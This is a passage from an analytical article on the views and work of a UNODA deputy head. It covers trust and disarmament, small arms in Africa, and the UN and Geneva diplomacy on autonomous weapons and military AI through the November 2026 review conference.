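Ebo gives interviews as a UN official, so they are not wholly personal either, but he chooses his own examples and sometimes says a view is his own. In an earlier interview, Exclusive News' *Deficit Has Stalled Disarmament Efforts*, which seems to date from 2023 or 2024, he argued that sorting disarmament by type of weapon is "of limited value" because the dangers interact. A cyberattack, for instance, could hit a nuclear system.

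This is truer of the dangers than of the remedies. Ebo himself noted that governments try to eliminate weapons of mass destruction but mostly try to control conventional ones. A police force may lawfully own rifles but not nerve gas, and the inspectors in Syria can rely on a ban on chemical weapons, while rifles are not banned. Whether a weapon is conventional therefore still determines much of what UNODA can ask of a government.

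He also told Exclusive News that a growing lack of trust had stalled disarmament. As trust falls, he argued, countries tend to arm, though they can choose to cooperate instead. He wanted governments to be more open about their weapons, for example by using the UN Register of Conventional Arms, because openness builds confidence and prevents miscalculation. He was less sure about the effect of rising military budgets, which might push governments to rethink their priorities or feed the fear that war is inevitable.

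One objection is that states often arm because they face real threats, and several governments made this case at the meetings on Ukraine where Ebo spoke. In May 2023 Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the Council that Ukrainians faced a choice between taking up arms and annihilation, UN Press reports. France and others cited Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises the right of self-defence. That December, Ukraine's delegate said that weapons in the hands of soldiers defending their homes should never count as a "factor of insecurity", according to UN Press.

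The objection holds for Ukraine, because its distrust of Russia was justified and trusting Russia more would have left it worse off. Openness about weapons can help two governments that fear each other and would both rather spend less, but it will not stop a government that has decided to attack. Ebo's account works better for arms races, where each side mistakes the other's defensive purchases for preparations for war. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in advance, and Ebo did not suggest how a government should do so in either interview. The UNODA briefings avoided the problem because they were based on the assumption that the transfers would continue, and focused on their legality and on diversion.

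In his third argument, Ebo told Mom that many of the grievances that make people within a country want guns come from bad governance, including political and economic exclusion. He said he "fully" agreed with Mohamed Ibn Chambas, the African Union's High Representative for disarmament, that Africa cannot silence its guns without fixing this. Ebo had attributed a similar argument to Chambas in the small arms speech he read for Nakamitsu in November 2025, so he clearly believes this point in the speech himself.

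The firmest evidence he offered, however, concerns the supply of weapons. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons, studied the stockpiles of four armed groups in the Sahel and found that at least a fifth of the recovered weapons had come from state custody in North and West Africa. That is also a failure of governance, but better security at armouries would help even if no grievances were resolved.

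The speech was more persuasive about demand for weapons, arguing that communities arm themselves because the state does not protect them. This applies the earlier argument about real threats to villages instead of countries. It also suggests a difficulty for weapons amnesties, since people who expect bandits but not the police have good reason to keep their rifles. Ebo had described much the same situation in 2004, when he wrote about Nigerians who trusted vigilantes more than the police. On this view, policing has to improve before, or at least alongside, the collection of weapons, which makes his years in security sector reform directly relevant to his present job.

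Finally, Ebo wants Nigeria and other African countries to agree on a common African contribution to disarmament policy. Otherwise, he told Mom, Africans might merely go along with the global agenda instead of owning it. This extends his 2007 argument about ECOWAS and donors to the whole continent and to disarmament. He noted that Nigeria had initiated the UN's disarmament fellowship programme, which trains officials from developing countries to take part in negotiations. But he added that "charity begins at home", and that Nigeria could lead the region only as far as its own capacity allowed.

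African governments can already put subjects on the agenda, as Sierra Leone did by convening the small arms debate of November 2025. Getting an agreement is harder. Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, which helps a lot in a vote but much less in talks that run by consensus, where a single objection can block agreement. If African governments settle a common position before the talks begin, it could still shape the drafts that everyone else has to negotiate over.

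## Work on military AI and autonomous weapons

Ebo's work at UNODA also covers autonomous weapons and military AI, which people often confuse. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, such as sorting surveillance footage, planning supply routes or suggesting targets to an officer. The categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Software that suggests a target is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person then decides whether to fire. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles may be an autonomous weapon without using any AI.

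A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore leave out much of military AI, including software that suggests targets for an officer to approve. An officer who approves a hundred of these targets in an hour is still formally in control, but has on average only 36 seconds to check each one.

### Geneva and New York

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in two forums. The older is a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention consists of a general treaty and separate protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently. The group's task has been to formulate elements of a possible new instrument. According to the agenda in a United Nations transcript of its second session of 2026, it was to use the existing protocols as an example and draw on legal, military and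 technological expertise. The convention's 128 member countries adopt protocols by consensus.

The other forum is the General Assembly in New York, where every UN member has a seat and a majority can win a vote. Its resolutions are generally only recommendations, but it can call a treaty conference or adopt a treaty that has failed elsewhere. Ebo and Prizeman describe how this happened with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference, the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

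UN work on military AI in general is less advanced. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* describes a series of discussions, rather than negotiations, that the office convened with South Korean funding. They gave governments a neutral setting to share knowledge with researchers, companies and campaigners and to look for practical ways to cooperate.

UNODA also addresses the risk that people will misuse civilian AI, such as by using drug-discovery software to design a poison. In May 2025 Ebo took part in a New York workshop on such misuse, which UNODA held with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and New York University. The project behind the workshop also produced a handbook. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to prevent this misuse, because developers of civilian AI are not making weapons and may never learn who uses their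 software.

### The consultations of May 2025

On 12 and 13 May 2025 the UN held its first meeting in New York specifically on autonomous weapons, according to *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states* by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty. The General Assembly had mandated the meeting in resolution 79/62, which it adopted on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

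Klare (2024), in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, wrote that the consultations were meant to advance slow-moving negotiations on a treaty or other agreement. The resolution is more cautious. The UN General Assembly warned of miscalculation, escalation and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups, but also recognised that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances. The mandate, reproduced on UNODA's page for the meeting, was for two days of "open informal consultations" to support the Geneva group's work. Delegates could raise matters the group had not discussed in detail but had no authority to negotiate.

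The talks started from *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General that summarises governments' definitions, worries and ideas for next steps without committing any of them to its wording. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), officials from 96 countries, about half the UN's membership, attended the talks, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaign groups.

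The first day opened with speeches and a briefing by the chair of the Geneva group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. René Holbach of UNODA then introduced the Secretary-General's report. The remaining sessions covered in turn legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, and finally regional conferences.

This programme was broader than the usual discussions in Geneva, which centre on the laws of war. Acheson (2025), in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS*, thought the attention to human rights was an important addition, because police and border guards might use autonomous weapons too. Malawi's delegate warned that algorithms could lead to killing based on skin colour, gender or race. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of specialists, said that generative AI produces false answers that are hard to tell from accurate ones, and that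 such errors can be managed but not eliminated.

African governments were fairly prominent at the consultations. Sierra Leone's foreign minister spoke at the opening, Nigeria spoke in three sessions, and the two countries hosted a reception with Costa Rica at Nigeria House. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists seven African governments among the speakers, but no joint African statement. When Ebo called later that year for a common African contribution to disarmament policy, he had recently seen African governments take an active part in these talks without making one.

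### Ebo's two speeches

Ebo spoke first on 12 May, giving the welcome, and also gave the closing remarks. UNODA's programme lists the welcome as given "on behalf of" Nakamitsu, and UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2025)* (2025) includes it among her office's statements. The programme lists the closing remarks under Ebo's own title, without mentioning Nakamitsu, and UNODA published them separately on 15 May.

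The closing speech is therefore more likely to be in Ebo's own words, but he was still speaking as deputy head of UNODA, which had organised the meeting. The office had to serve governments on both sides of a treaty debate, while the UN Secretary-General had publicly taken one side.

Acheson's account quotes about a dozen participants but not Ebo. Acheson works for Reaching Critical Will, which campaigns for a treaty, and would probably have mentioned it if a senior UN official had openly backed either side from the podium. The omission is weak evidence that Ebo did not take a position in the dispute over where to negotiate.

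### The dispute over a treaty

In a video message, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*, Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a legally binding instrument by 2026. He wanted international law to ban machines that can take human lives without human control. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had joined him in an appeal for treaty negotiations in October 2023. In her message to the meeting, *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) saw "some progress" in Geneva since then.

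Stop Killer Robots argued for a treaty on grounds of dignity and responsibility in its *Speech Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SGs report* (2025). It said that a machine cannot recognise the value of a human life. It also said that an operator cannot fully foresee what an unpredictable weapon will do, so it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful killing, which would leave victims without a remedy. The argument about responsibility is stronger against some weapons than others. An operator can foresee fairly well what a ship's gun will do if it fires only at fast objects coming from the open sea, but it is much harder to predict what a drone will do when it searches a town for people who look like fighters.

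Many supporters of a treaty therefore want to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can operate with "meaningful human control", and to regulate the rest. That phrase is hard to define. It could mean that a person must approve every attack, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons. It could also mean only that a person must set limits beforehand on the type of target, the area and the time, which would allow many of them.

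The sharpest disagreement in New York, however, was about the forum. Australia, speaking for 21 states including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, argued that a process outside the Geneva group "would take us backwards rather than forwards", as Acheson reports. The Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists all 21. Israel, Russia and the United States also objected to a parallel process. Acheson accuses these three and South Korea of systematically blocking meaningful results in Geneva. But a state can want to stay in Geneva without opposing rules, and Acheson does not accuse the other 20 states in Australia's group of blocking results.

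Other governments replied that the Geneva talks were too slow. Egypt said that technology had far outpaced diplomacy. Brazil complained that some states act as if they could veto the substance of talks and even the agendas. Amnesty International urged the General Assembly to pass a resolution starting negotiations the following year.

Acheson says most of the states and campaign groups present strongly supported a treaty. That may be right, but the meeting probably made support look stronger than it was. The list of speakers names about 40 governments individually. Austria, which supports a treaty, spoke in seven sessions. China, India, Israel, South Korea and the United States each spoke only in the session with the chair of the Geneva group, and Russia spoke in two sessions. The countries whose agreement matters most for controlling advanced weapons were largely silent when the meeting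 discussed the substance.

Both sides can point to past treaties. Like-minded governments negotiated bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN when talks under the Geneva convention could not produce them. Governments also adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without consensus, by 122 votes to 1 in 2017. But no nuclear-armed state took part in those negotiations or is bound by the treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise fail to bind the main military powers if they stayed away. It might still set a standard that makes these weapons harder to defend in public, but that would be less than the ban Guterres asked for.

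### Ebo on consensus

The best evidence of Ebo's own thinking is his paper with Prizeman on consensus, which appeared nine months after the consultations. They write that consensus has helped keep a wide range of states, including military powers, in the Geneva convention, and that states sceptical of new rules have engaged in the talks on autonomous weapons. They also write that consensus has made substantive progress difficult.

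Several of their suggestions favour more voting. States could require consensus for substantive decisions but not for procedural ones, particularly where a few governments use procedure to stop a discussion from starting. Ebo and Prizeman add that an outcome with broad majority support may be worth pursuing if consensus would produce a "lowest common denominator" result. In a footnote, they say that limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them, but that more flexible decision-making could plausibly win broad support for some rules based on humanitarian law. Many of the proposed rules on autonomous weapons are of that kind.

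Another of their suggestions, however, favours Geneva. States might keep consensus for agreements that require tangible action at home and accept a lower threshold for political declarations. Under this approach, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would need consensus, because governments would have to change how they design, test and use weapons.

Ebo and Prizeman do not say which consideration should be decisive for autonomous weapons. In their paper, they are more open to majority decisions than Australia's group was, but they do not call for moving the talks to New York.

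### The review conference of November 2026

The UN and the Red Cross issued another joint appeal in August 2026, shortly before the Geneva group's last session. A review conference of the whole convention followed in Geneva from 16 November. According to *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), governments were to consider material that could form the basis of a future instrument.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened text to opposition from big arms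 producers, including Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

The wording is a small advance, because the task is now to produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. But governments have not settled what the instrument will contain or whether it will be legally binding. Løvold points out that they would have to adopt it as a binding protocol at a later meeting, which could cause further delay. Guterres's 2026 deadline will therefore pass without a treaty.

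Both problems that Ebo and Prizeman had described in February appeared in the same week. One government used a procedural objection to hold up the start of the conference, and to reach consensus, states accepted a text that committed nobody to a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay puts civilians at risk because armies are already using the technology on the battlefield.

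Governments that want to move faster could still ask the General Assembly to open treaty negotiations by majority vote. That would remove Russia's veto, but neither Russia nor the United States would have to take part in the negotiations or join the treaty.
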